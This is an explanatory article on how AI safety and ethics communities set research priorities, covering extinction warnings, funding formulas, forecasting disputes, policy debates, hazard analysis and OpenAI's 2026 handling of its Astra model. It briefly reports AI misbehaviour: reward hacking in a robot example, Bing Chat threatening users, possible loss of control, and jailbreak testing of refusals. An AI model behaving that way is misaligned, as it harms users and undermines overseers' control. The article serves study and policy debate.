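# How AI safety communities set research priorities, and how public warnings affect funding, regulation and trust

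## Two ways of working on AI risk

AI safety is the effort to prevent harm from artificial intelligence, whether from products already in use or from future systems that people might be unable to control. The field has too few researchers and too little money to work on every problem, so people choose among them in two main ways. Engineering-focused safety practice starts from existing systems. Its practitioners test these systems, analyse how they fail, build safeguards and monitor the results. Other people start from arguments about catastrophes that future systems could cause, and many of them issue public warnings, which are statements to the public or to governments that AI could cause a catastrophe. In both approaches, the case for working on a problem depends on its importance (how much harm a solution would avert) and its tractability (how much progress a given sum of money would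 buy).

### A test and a safeguard

A typical engineering-focused project begins when a developer has trained a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and wants to know whether it could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. Biologists list the steps where such a person would currently get stuck. The testing team turns those steps into an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. The evaluation might be a set of questions about laboratory work with known answers, or a trial in which some volunteers plan a harmless stand-in experiment with the model's help and others plan it with only a search engine. The difference between the two groups' results measures how much the model helps.

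The team then compares the result with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. If the model reaches the threshold, or the team cannot rule this out, engineers add a safeguard, such as a separate program that blocks requests about growing viruses. Other testers try to get past the filter, and the engineers fix any weaknesses they find and keep watching for misuse after release. Each further piece of work is based on a result that somebody else can check. This approach is limited because a team can test only for abilities it has thought of, and only in models that already exist.

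### A sentence for the public

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence warning at the top of its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. It says that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside "pandemics and nuclear war". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, signed it. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed, but the leaders of Meta did not.

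The sentence gives no probability or date for extinction, doesn't explain how it would happen and proposes no law. The organisers kept it short deliberately. They explained in a preamble, which appears in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a succinct text might open up discussion. Their forum announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, gives a more political aim, which was to move the subject further into the "overton window", the range of opinions that people can voice and still be taken seriously. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told the Australian broadcaster ABC that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are", as Vincent reported in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*. The only evidence the statement gives is its list of names, which shows what prominent people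 were willing to sign, and readers have to decide how far to trust those people's judgment.

### From Wiener to the letters of 2023

Both ways of working already appear in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article by the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960). Wiener began by observing that existing checkers programs, which learned from past games, could outplay their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours. This led him to warn that machines act faster than people can understand them, so human criticism may come long after it could have helped. He also warned that a machine pursues the purpose its makers gave it, which may not be the one they wanted. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output could go bankrupt making bottles that don't sell, and a machine that learned from war games could win on points at the cost of national survival.

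For decades, such worries produced little that anyone could test. Burden et al. (2023), in a chapter of *The Era of Global Risk*, describe most thinking about human-level AI before the turn of the millennium as extremely speculative. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) then gave the subject a vocabulary. He sorted risks by how many people they threaten, how severe the harm would be and how likely it is, and he called the worst category "existential risks", meaning those that threaten human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. One of his examples is a superintelligence, a machine far beyond human ability, that is given a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device to solve it.

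Bostrom also explained why he would not wait for test results. People learned to manage car accidents and epidemics by trial and error, but he argued that this approach is ineffective against existential risks. He held that a subjective probability of disaster was enough to make something a risk. He therefore counted the first atomic bomb test, because there was some concern at the time that it might ignite the atmosphere, although physicists now know it could not have.

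Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, supplied much of the argument about AI in particular. He and colleagues at the institute took up the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine clever enough to improve itself would find further improvements and soon far surpass human intelligence. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that the institute aimed to prevent a catastrophe from such an explosion. Yudkowsky (2008) also argued in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* that people overestimate how well they understand AI and, with little data to correct them, may miss the most important risks.

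In January 2015 these writers and mainstream computer scientists signed the same letter. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, reports over 70 early signatories, including Bostrom and Yudkowsky. More than 11,000 people have since signed the letter itself, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The signatories name the end of disease and poverty as a possible benefit, mention "potential pitfalls" without describing any, and recommend more research on making AI systems "do what we want them to do". The letter never uses the word "extinction" and hardly counts as a public warning, though Elon Musk promised $10 million in research grants within days, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots.

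Some researchers in the field did not want to discuss longer-term issues. In *Transcript*, an interview with Amodei and the risk researcher Seth Baum, Conn (2016) recalled watching four White House symposia that summer and hearing researchers repeatedly insist that talks should cover only short-term issues.

A paper from June 2016 offered a way around that quarrel. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, set the extreme scenarios aside, on the ground that nobody needs them to discuss accidents productively and that they invite speculation without precision. An accident, in their definition, happens when a designer has a task in mind and the system built for it produces harmful and unexpected results. They traced accidents to a wrong objective, to an objective too expensive to check often, or to bad behaviour during and after learning, and illustrated five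 research problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

- **Negative side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- **Reward hacking:** rewarded for seeing no mess, it switches off its own camera.
- **Scalable oversight:** it must learn to throw out sweet wrappers but keep lost phones, although it can ask people only occasionally.
- **Safe exploration:** while trying out mopping methods, it puts a wet mop into an electrical socket.
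- **Distributional shift:** habits it learned in an office turn out to be dangerous on a factory floor.

In the pages on side effects, the authors test possible remedies by looking for cases where they fail. One remedy is to penalise the robot for changing its surroundings, using the distance d(s_i, s_0) between the present state s_i and the starting state s_0. This fails because the robot would then resist every change, including changes that people make. A better penalty compares the future under the robot's current policy with the future under a passive policy, π_null, such as standing still. But standing still is not always passive, for instance when the robot is carrying a heavy box. Researchers can experiment on this small-scale version of the problem Bostrom describes, in which a machine wrecks the solar system to finish a sum.

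Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, wrote on Google's research blog that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative", and that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was meant to ground it in machine-learning research. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, credit the paper with turning philosophical concerns into a technical agenda. However, it proposed research rather than reporting findings. Its robot is fictional, and its case for urgency rests on trends that were expected to continue, above all the trend towards systems that act with less supervision. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) later checked the agenda by pairing three of its five problems with real cases and looking for aspects of the harm that the original categories leave out.

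By 2023 the tone of the open letters had changed. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, described an "out-of-control race" and asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts were to write shared safety rules that outsiders would audit. The letter also proposed policies including new regulators, liability for harm and public money for technical safety research. More than 31,000 people signed it. The extinction statement, which followed ten weeks later, made a graver claim but no demands.

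Engineering-focused practice and public warning are two kinds of work, and one person may do both during the same period. Jacob Steinhardt and Paul Christiano signed the 2015 letter and then co-wrote "Concrete Problems". Amodei, its first author, signed the extinction statement while heading a company that builds frontier models. The Center for AI Safety includes both research and advocacy in its mission.

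### Where safety and ethics researchers disagree

A third community studies harm that AI already does, such as biased hiring software, surveillance and the mistreatment of workers. Its members usually call their field AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller trace it to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science. They write that safety researchers tend to explain harm by looking for a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers ask whose interests the objective represents. The two groups seldom write papers together.

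The pause letter made the tension public. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, report that many researchers who study present harms objected to its attention to speculative risks, whereas Roytburg and Miller take its broad support as a sign of common ground. Both accounts could be true, because the total of 31,000 signatures does not show how many came from each field. Bristow and colleagues warn that the two camps are partly caricatures and that people within each disagree about much. From their reading of the debate, rather than a survey, they list four real differences: how likely uncontrollable AI is, which values come first, academic culture, and how much power developers have over the effects of their technology. Views on likelihood and values most directly affect what to work on first, and the disagreement about likelihood also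 contributes to a dispute over whether the total attention and money available is fixed.

Safety researchers generally expect that if AI keeps developing, someone will eventually be able to build autonomous systems that people cannot control at all. Ethics researchers think the chance of this happening in the foreseeable future is negligible or zero. A moratorium therefore seems proportionate to people who hold the first view, while those who hold the second see it as a distraction, and perhaps one that benefits AI companies. Critics point out that talk of extinction makes a company's product sound powerful and draws regulators away from copyright, privacy and pay. The warnings could still be true even if companies benefit from them.

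Safety and ethics researchers tend to differ over whose harms should come first. Bristow and colleagues find mainly utilitarian values in safety research, which aims to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations. Bostrom argued in *Global Policy* in 2013 that, on many theories of value, even a small cut in existential risk has enormous expected value. With 8 billion people alive, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives on average, and counting future generations multiplies that figure. Ethics researchers tend to give priority to people who already carry the heaviest burdens, whose harms are easy to miss in an average over all humanity. Wang's *Contesting AI Safety* (2024) shows the same split in uses of the word "safety", which can mean keeping risk in normal use below an acceptable level or preventing a mass catastrophe. Wang cites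 Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, who asked whether a faked explicit photograph in the hands of an abusive partner is not "existential" for the woman in it.

Many ethics researchers argue that work on extinction takes funds, talent and headlines from people whom AI is harming now. Some safety researchers deny that the two causes compete, or that safety has more of these resources. Roytburg and Miller also describe a complaint against the ethics side, that its goals can be hard to act on because an engineer may not know how to build a demand for "justice" into a model. The argument over resources is the easiest of these to check because anyone can count grants and news articles, but those counts can't settle how much weight future generations deserve.

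### Frames and kinds of evidence

Arguments about warnings are often about framing, which is the choice of what aspect of a subject to emphasize, such as danger, benefit, jobs or extinction. Alarmist framing stresses severe danger, while reassuring framing stresses benefit and control. Either kind of message can be true or false, although critics of the extinction debate use "alarmism" as a reproach. A fear appeal is a message meant to persuade by describing a threat. Safety researchers also use reassuring frames. For example, Amodei and colleagues opened "Concrete Problems" by calling AI "likely to be overwhelmingly beneficial for humanity".

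Researchers have used several kinds of evidence to study how the field sets priorities and what effects its messages have. The table lists each kind of evidence with the question it is suited to answer.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Theory | Does a feared outcome follow from its premises, and which premise carries the most weight? |
| Tests and incidents | What can present systems do, how do they fail, and did a safeguard hold? |
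| Expert surveys | Which problems do specialists rank first, and how widely do they disagree? |
| Publication records and fieldwork | Who works on what, with whom, and how do they decide? |
| Grant records | Where did the money go, and did the pattern change after a warning? |
| Survey experiments, which show randomly chosen groups different messages and compare their answers | Does one frame change beliefs or policy support more than another? |
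| Opinion polls | How common is a view, and has it become more so? |
| Case histories with process tracing, which tests a claim of cause and effect in one case against the order of events, the documents and rival explanations | Did a warning help to bring about a particular law? |

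## How priorities are argued for when the evidence is thin

### Ranking by risk and ranking by the dollar

Engineers who work on the safety of aircraft or chemical plants usually rank the ways a system could cause harm by multiplying the probability of each by its severity, then deal with the largest result first. Many of the numbers come from past failures. AI has a much shorter record, so people who rank its risks often rely on expert judgment. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports one such exercise with 272 experts. They disagreed more about risks with no historical base rate, such as misalignment (systems pursuing goals that their developers did not intend). The survey did not cover whether anyone could reduce each risk, so the ranking reflects only how dangerous the risks are. A catastrophic risk that no available tool can reduce might call for limits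 on deployment, while a moderate risk with an easy fix might deserve money immediately.

Many philanthropic funders build that consideration into their rule. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from a non-profit that gives career advice, starts from the expected good that one more unit of resources would do. The unit could be a dollar or a year of someone's work. The framework splits this quantity into three factors:

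good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

Multiplying importance, tractability and neglectedness gives the good done per dollar, or the harm averted per dollar when the goal is to prevent harm. Tractability is the share of the problem that doubling the resources would solve. Neglectedness is the proportion by which one more dollar increases existing resources. A million dollars doubles the resources of a field that spends a million, but adds only 1% to those of a field that spends a hundred million.

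One argument for funding a topic is neglectedness, the likelihood that others will leave the work undone. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, prefers causes that get little attention from other donors, all else equal. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) applied similar reasoning to Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, looking for safety topics on which the companies published little and had little commercial reason to do more. For one such topic, the danger that arises when several AI systems interact, they found no papers from the companies. They added that such a gap does not by itself make a topic a good use of money, since the research might be unpromising.

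*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) describes two common mistakes in using the formula. People overweight neglectedness because it is the easiest factor to estimate. They also forget that the formula is for deciding where one extra person or dollar should go. If a whole research community followed it away from a popular problem, that problem would soon be neglected. In practice the formula often serves as a checklist, and *Effective Altruism*, an essay on the blog Thing of Things, notes that very few people try to solve the equation. One exception is *Expert Survey* (2025), which multiplies specialists' ratings of importance and tractability to rank areas of research.

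### A common harm against a rare catastrophe

An example with invented numbers shows how the two rules work. Suppose bad medical advice from chatbots will kill 2,000 people over the next decade. The world spends $100 million on the problem, and doubling that would prevent 20% of the deaths. A $10 million donation would raise spending by 10%, so it would prevent 2,000 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 40 deaths.

Now suppose that an AI-assisted attack might kill 10 million people in the same decade, that the world spends $50 million on preventing it, and that doubling that spending would remove only 1% of the risk. The same $10 million would raise spending by 20%. If the attack has probability p, the donation averts p × 10,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.20 = 20,000p deaths on average.

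| Probability of the attack | Expected deaths from the attack | Deaths averted by $10 million | Larger risk | Better use of $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 2 | Medical advice | Medical advice |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 20 | Attack | Medical advice |
| 0.2% | 20,000 | 40 | Attack | Equal |
| 1% | 100,000 | 200 | Attack | Attack |
| 5% | 500,000 | 1,000 | Attack | Attack |

At 0.01% the donor does twenty times more good by funding work on medical advice, and at 5% the donor does 25 times more good by funding work on the attack. The ranking under the engineering rule changes earlier, at 0.02%, because that rule leaves out cost. Between 0.02% and 0.2%, an engineer would rank the attack first, while the donor would still fund work on medical advice. So either rule can favour present harms or remote ones.

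The size of the catastrophe matters as much as its probability. If the attack would kill all 8 billion people alive and everything else stayed the same, the donor should switch once its probability reached one in 400,000. Even the lowest probability in the table would then favour work against the attack, without counting future generations.

### Whether anyone can estimate the chance of extinction

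The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that nobody has a sound way to estimate the probability of human extinction from AI. A forecaster can justify a probability from past cases, as car insurers do with accident records. AI-caused extinction has no similar past cases, and they think the usual substitutes, such as animal extinctions or the industrial revolution, are no guide to whether people will lose control of a superintelligent machine.

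A forecaster could also work from a theory. This works for asteroids because astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts, from which they can extrapolate to large ones, and can use physics to estimate roughly how large an impact would ruin agriculture worldwide. No comparable theory covers technical progress and government, so forecasters must rely on personal judgment, which varies enormously. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records on other questions, tried to persuade one another. The AI experts' median estimate for the probability of human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. A high estimate from the first group was at least a hundred times a low estimate from the second, enough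 to reverse the ranking in the invented example.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that track records can show whom to trust. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this cautious forecaster gives the wrong probability for only one event in a hundred, and is off by at most one percentage point. If ε is the 1% floor, the better forecaster's average advantage is about ε² under the logarithmic score, a standard way of grading forecasts. Each forecaster would have to make roughly 1/ε⁴ forecasts, or 100 million, before that advantage could be told apart from chance. Under the Brier score, which is based on squared errors, it would take about 1/ε⁶, or a trillion.

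Those totals depend heavily on the two forecasters answering different questions, most of them about ordinary events. If both answered the same questions, all about events with a true probability below 1%, the logarithmic score would usually distinguish between them after about a thousand questions. But nobody has a thousand settled questions about events that resemble human extinction, so the lack of similar cases remains the stronger objection.

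Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, which encourages unsure forecasters to report the upper end of their range. Narayanan and Kapoor do not discuss why the estimates might be too low, because they think those who want to restrict people's freedom bear the burden of proof. A government that bans the open release of AI models, for example, owes an explanation to everyone who would have benefited from them. They would still use forecasts of nearer and better-defined events, such as AI's effect on jobs, and they favour policies that help even if the risk of extinction is negligible.

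They go further and claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader replied beneath the essay that nobody can be confident restrictions would raise the risk if nobody can estimate it. Hickman (2024) makes the same point in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* by asking "by how much?" Hickman disclosed having worked for Metaculus, a forecasting website.

She mainly argues that everyone who takes a position on AI policy already has some probability in mind, and that giving a number is clearer than saying "negligible" or "very unlikely". She imagines a sceptic who puts the risk of extinction at one in a million and the chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack shutting down the American power grid for a day at 1%. After such an attack, the sceptic would raise the risk of extinction to one in a thousand. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of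 the attack multiplied by a one-in-a-thousand risk after it is one in 100,000, already ten times the sceptic's starting figure. If anything, the inconsistency supports her argument, because nobody could have found it if the sceptic had only said "very unlikely".

Her evidence that forecasts can guide decisions is weaker. She cites Metaculus, where the forecast probability of a Russian invasion of Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, thirteen days before the invasion, while newspapers and politicians contradicted one another. Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that forecasting works for geopolitics, where outcomes are often known within weeks and past wars offer some guidance.

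Even careful models can produce very different estimates of risk. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay for a forecasting contest, Bates put the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, below the 7% to 35% that the contest had treated as a probable range. Bates argues that a single average is misleading when the probabilities of the steps leading to a catastrophe are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. He calculates that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

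The two sides disagree mainly about the expected-value rule's use of averages. In the invented example, a donor who thinks 0.01% and 5% equally likely to be the right figure should use their mean, about 2.5%. The $10 million then averts about 500 deaths in the attack, compared with 40 from bad medical advice. Under this rule, a deeply uncertain donor should favour work on the catastrophe, because the highest plausible figure largely determines the average. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. They think it reckless to base drastic policy on such reasoning. Their objection is strongest against costly and coercive measures, and much weaker against a donor choosing between two research grants, since they expressly exclude private decisions from their argument.

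In a comment on the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's newsletter, a researcher who models AI risk suggested a more modest use of probabilities, which is to start with the decision and ask what probability would change it. The donor in the example needs to know only whether the probability of the attack is above or below 0.2%. People who disagree about the exact figure may agree about that, although the tournament's results suggest that they often won't.

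### Acting before the evidence is in

Governments can't always wait for better estimates. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) synthesises the evidence on general-purpose AI with contributions from over 100 experts. It is part of a series commissioned by countries at the 2023 AI summit in Bletchley, England. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" that arises because AI develops quickly, while evidence about its risks and possible remedies arrives slowly. As the law firm Wiggin summarises the choice, policymakers can act on limited evidence and perhaps hold back innovation, or wait for sufficient evidence and intervene too late. Early action can also lock in rules that don't work. The report recommends no particular policy.

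During the debate over SB 1047, a California bill on advanced AI models, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that governments should meet a "high evidentiary standard" before adopting "highly committal policy", because laws based on a poor understanding of the risks may do more harm than good. They wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, meaning the risk AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. They also proposed a blueprint that matches possible future findings with policy responses, so that people who disagree about whether AI will soon make cyberattacks much worse could still agree on what to do if it does. Developers' capability thresholds follow the same if-then logic.

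Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that a high standard of proof favours whatever is easy to study and whatever companies choose to reveal. For example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023. Microsoft fixed the product but never published a report on what had gone wrong, so outside researchers could not learn from it. Companies also employ or fund many of the researchers who produce the evidence. Casper and colleagues compare the calls for more proof with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' use of scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. They point out that *A Path* did not disclose the company ties of five of its seventeen authors, among them Meta's vice-president of AI research. Those ties are a good reason to read the article carefully, but they do not refute its argument.

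Casper and colleagues also cite the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded on its tenth in 1986. Nine successes are weak evidence of safety, because a shuttle with a 5% chance of disaster on each flight would survive nine in a row about 63% of the time. But engineers had warned against the launch, and the run of successes made it easier for managers to overrule them. The case is therefore a better argument for taking early warnings seriously than for acting with no evidence.

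Casper and colleagues' most useful contribution is to distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a rule requiring nutrition labels concerns process. They accept that ignorance can be a reason to postpone a ban, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, since a duty to test, document and report would produce the missing evidence. They list fifteen such measures, including registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the UK had adopted only one, a government AI institute.

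This narrows the dispute considerably. Bommasani and colleagues also want more transparency and incident reporting, and they say a registry of capable models might help. But they want more study of which models the rules should cover, because they see no solid evidence for the existing thresholds based on the computing power used in training. Casper and colleagues would accept a crude threshold now. They reason that the worst result is some unnecessary paperwork. They call that burden practically negligible without measuring it, though they note that leading developers have already promised to do some of the more burdensome things on the list.

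The two sides later moved closer. In July 2025, all seventeen researchers who wrote *A Path* and three others published a paper in *Science*, which Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025) announced. They acknowledged that industries had used demands for evidence to excuse inaction, and recommended mandatory disclosure and legal protection for outside researchers. A month earlier, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) had counted modelling, simulation and adversarial testing as evidence, as well as observed harm. On that view, a well-supported prediction can justify a policy before anyone is hurt, but the view does not settle how much support a prediction needs.

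### Who should give up computing power for safety

Some decisions about priorities may not require agreement on the probability of catastrophe. One is where to find the computing power if a regulator wants an AI developer to do more safety research. The developer must take it either from serving customers or from making its models more capable. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, asks which source is cheaper.

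The model follows one developer from the point at which AI automates coding to the point at which it outperforms the best human experts. At full speed this takes 18 months, with 50% of computing power going to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. Total computing power doubles every six months. The regulator tries to minimise the chance that people permanently lose control of AI, but must limit both the delay and the loss of service to customers. In the main case, customers may lose at most 11.5% of the service they would have received during the 18 months. The danger at any moment, λ, is

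λ = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

where F is the level of capability and S is the stock of safety knowledge. The h term is the danger of operating at a given level for another month, and the k term is the danger of each further step up. Adding log 2 to S halves all later danger. If H is the total danger over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

Slowing capability research gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate, but it prolongs exposure to risk at each capability level and delays the better service customers would get at the end. Gan finds that the choice depends on the value of finishing, which frees the computing power that capability research was using. If customers could use all of that power, delay would hurt them a great deal, so safety research should draw its computing power from customer service instead. If they could use none of it, capability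 research should give up some too. In the main case, the dividing line is a customer share of 63.5% after completion.

That line depends on the assumptions. Capability research becomes a better source of computing power when cutting it causes little delay, when safety knowledge grows largely without extra computing power, or when customers' losses mount quickly as their share shrinks. One frontier developer's 2026 accounts show that at least 73% of its spending on computing power goes to uses other than serving paying customers. On those figures, Gan finds capability research the better source even if customers could use all the computing power it frees. A regulator willing to accept larger losses of service should also take more from capability research, because each further cut in service hurts customers more than the last.

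Whatever the funding source, Gan recommends spending relatively more on safety early, because knowledge gained early reduces all later danger. A developer loses little by committing to fixed shares before anyone knows how well safety research works, unless that research also makes models more capable. If customers pay and the effort is concentrated early, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51% or, if it starts at 25%, to 14%.

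The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would reduce the 75% to 40%, so the model assumes that safety research is tractable. Gan does not present these figures as estimates of the real danger. However, the dividing line between the two sources is the same whether the starting figure is 75% or 25%, because changing the overall level of danger changes the benefit from each source in the same proportion. The probability still matters for how much service customers should give up, but the model takes that amount as given.

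## What tests and incidents show, and how developers act on them

Gan's model takes the level of danger as given. Safety staff at an AI company start more narrowly, with a particular way one AI model could do harm. They have to decide whether that risk deserves engineers and computing power ahead of other work.

### From a hazard to a decision

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) uses a definition of "hazard" from Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of software safety engineering. A hazard is a state of a system that will lead to an accident if the conditions around it are bad enough. By this definition, it is a hazard for an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, to have an internet connection that nobody knows about, even if it never uses the connection.

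Staff next design an evaluation for the ability or tendency that would turn the hazard into an accident. Companies usually plan to test models during training, before release and after it. As in the virus example, a model that reaches the capability threshold in the company's safety policy needs stronger safeguards. Managers then decide whether to release the model, offer it to a few users or hold it back. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, introduced the idea of such safety policies in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve examples.

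Thresholds affect priorities because developers cannot release a model without the safeguards the policy requires, so they put those safeguards ahead of work that would merely be useful. If nobody has written a test for a hazard, work on it doesn't get the same priority.

Developers can argue for release with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case is useful because it shows which claims lack evidence. For example, if a model refuses nearly all harmful requests, that supports the claim that ordinary users can't easily misuse it, but doesn't show whether the model might attack something without being asked.

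### Testing a model apart from its setting

Roel Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, argues in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) that developers concentrate too much on the model and confuse safety with reliability. A model is reliable if it does its job correctly, and engineers can measure that on the model alone. Safety also depends on the users, the operators and the rules they work under. An accurate facial recognition system is reliable but unsafe if people use it to marginalise a minority. Weather models make mistakes, but flying stays safe because pilots get live measurements and train for sudden changes.

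His 2022 chapter illustrates the difference with a crash in May 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot failed to brake for a lorry crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. Tesla stressed that drivers must stay attentive. American investigators found that the car could not recognise a crossing lorry and that its design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. Improving the car's score on a vision test would have addressed only the first fault.

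Hazard analysis is the systematic search for dangerous states and for ways to prevent them. One common method, failure mode and effects analysis, takes a system apart and asks how each piece could fail. The analyst scores every failure from 1 to 10 on three scales and multiplies the scores:

risk priority number = severity × likelihood × difficulty of detection

A failure that scores 9 for severity, 2 for probability and 8 for difficulty of detection gets 144, so it goes ahead of one that scores 4, 6 and 2, which gets 48. This method multiplies the engineering rule of severity times probability by a detection score, and it too leaves out cost. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) sets out the procedure for AI developers, but its list reverses the detection scale, which would put easily detected failures first.

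Every piece can work and the whole can still cause harm, so Leveson and a colleague developed System Theoretic Process Analysis, which examines how the people and machines in a system control one another. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied it to three AI systems. One was a Dutch program that would warn doctors when a premature baby was likely to develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The analysis has four steps:

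1. The analyst lists the losses that matter, here a baby's death or injury, wasted time, the doctor's reputation and the privacy of medical data, and the hazards that could cause them.
2. A diagram shows who controls what, and what information comes back. If the hospital obliges doctors to follow the program, it controls their decisions, although its designers meant it only to advise.
3. The analyst looks for unsafe control actions, such as a false alarm, or an alarm that comes too late.
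4. For each one, the analyst works out how it could lead to a loss. A doctor who doesn't understand why the alarm went off might order the wrong test.

A test of the program's accuracy would detect false alarms but miss the hospital's rule and the doctor's misunderstanding. Across the three cases, Rismani and colleagues also found a lack of feedback between teams, for instance when developers train a model on data that others collected years earlier for another purpose.

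The evidence that developers would benefit from these methods is still thin. The three analyses show that the method can be applied to AI, but the study was not designed to test whether it reduces accidents. In interviews for the 2022 study, the first reaction of 30 practitioners from six companies was that such methods would give their work a useful structure but would be hard to fit into the industry's pace. Dobbe's examples do not fully support his conclusion that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms. Developers cannot foresee every use of a general model, but they do control who gets access, which tools the model can use and where their own staff test it.

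### GPT-6 Astra

On 6 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) made this public the next day. Under the company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High, the level below.

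OpenAI acted before it had determined whether Astra was below the threshold. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent. This follows the if-then logic that Bommasani and colleagues recommend to governments, but reverses the burden of proof, because OpenAI had to apply the safeguards unless it could show that the model was below the threshold.

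OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports the further tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so staff built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra again did much better than Sol, and in the process it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by human experts, it also found new ways into a well-defended browser and operating system. On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, the first of its models at that level, and said in the same post that it would release the model soon.

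The framework allows this if the safeguards reduce the risk of severe harm far enough. OpenAI had to address both malicious users and the chance that the model would attack something unasked. To test for misuse, it used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for hacking help, compared with 59% for Sol. About one request in twelve still got past the model, so OpenAI added separate filters and limited access. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work, and a programme for defenders, Daybreak Blue, was to follow. Ordinary users got a more restricted version and a warning that the filters might sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

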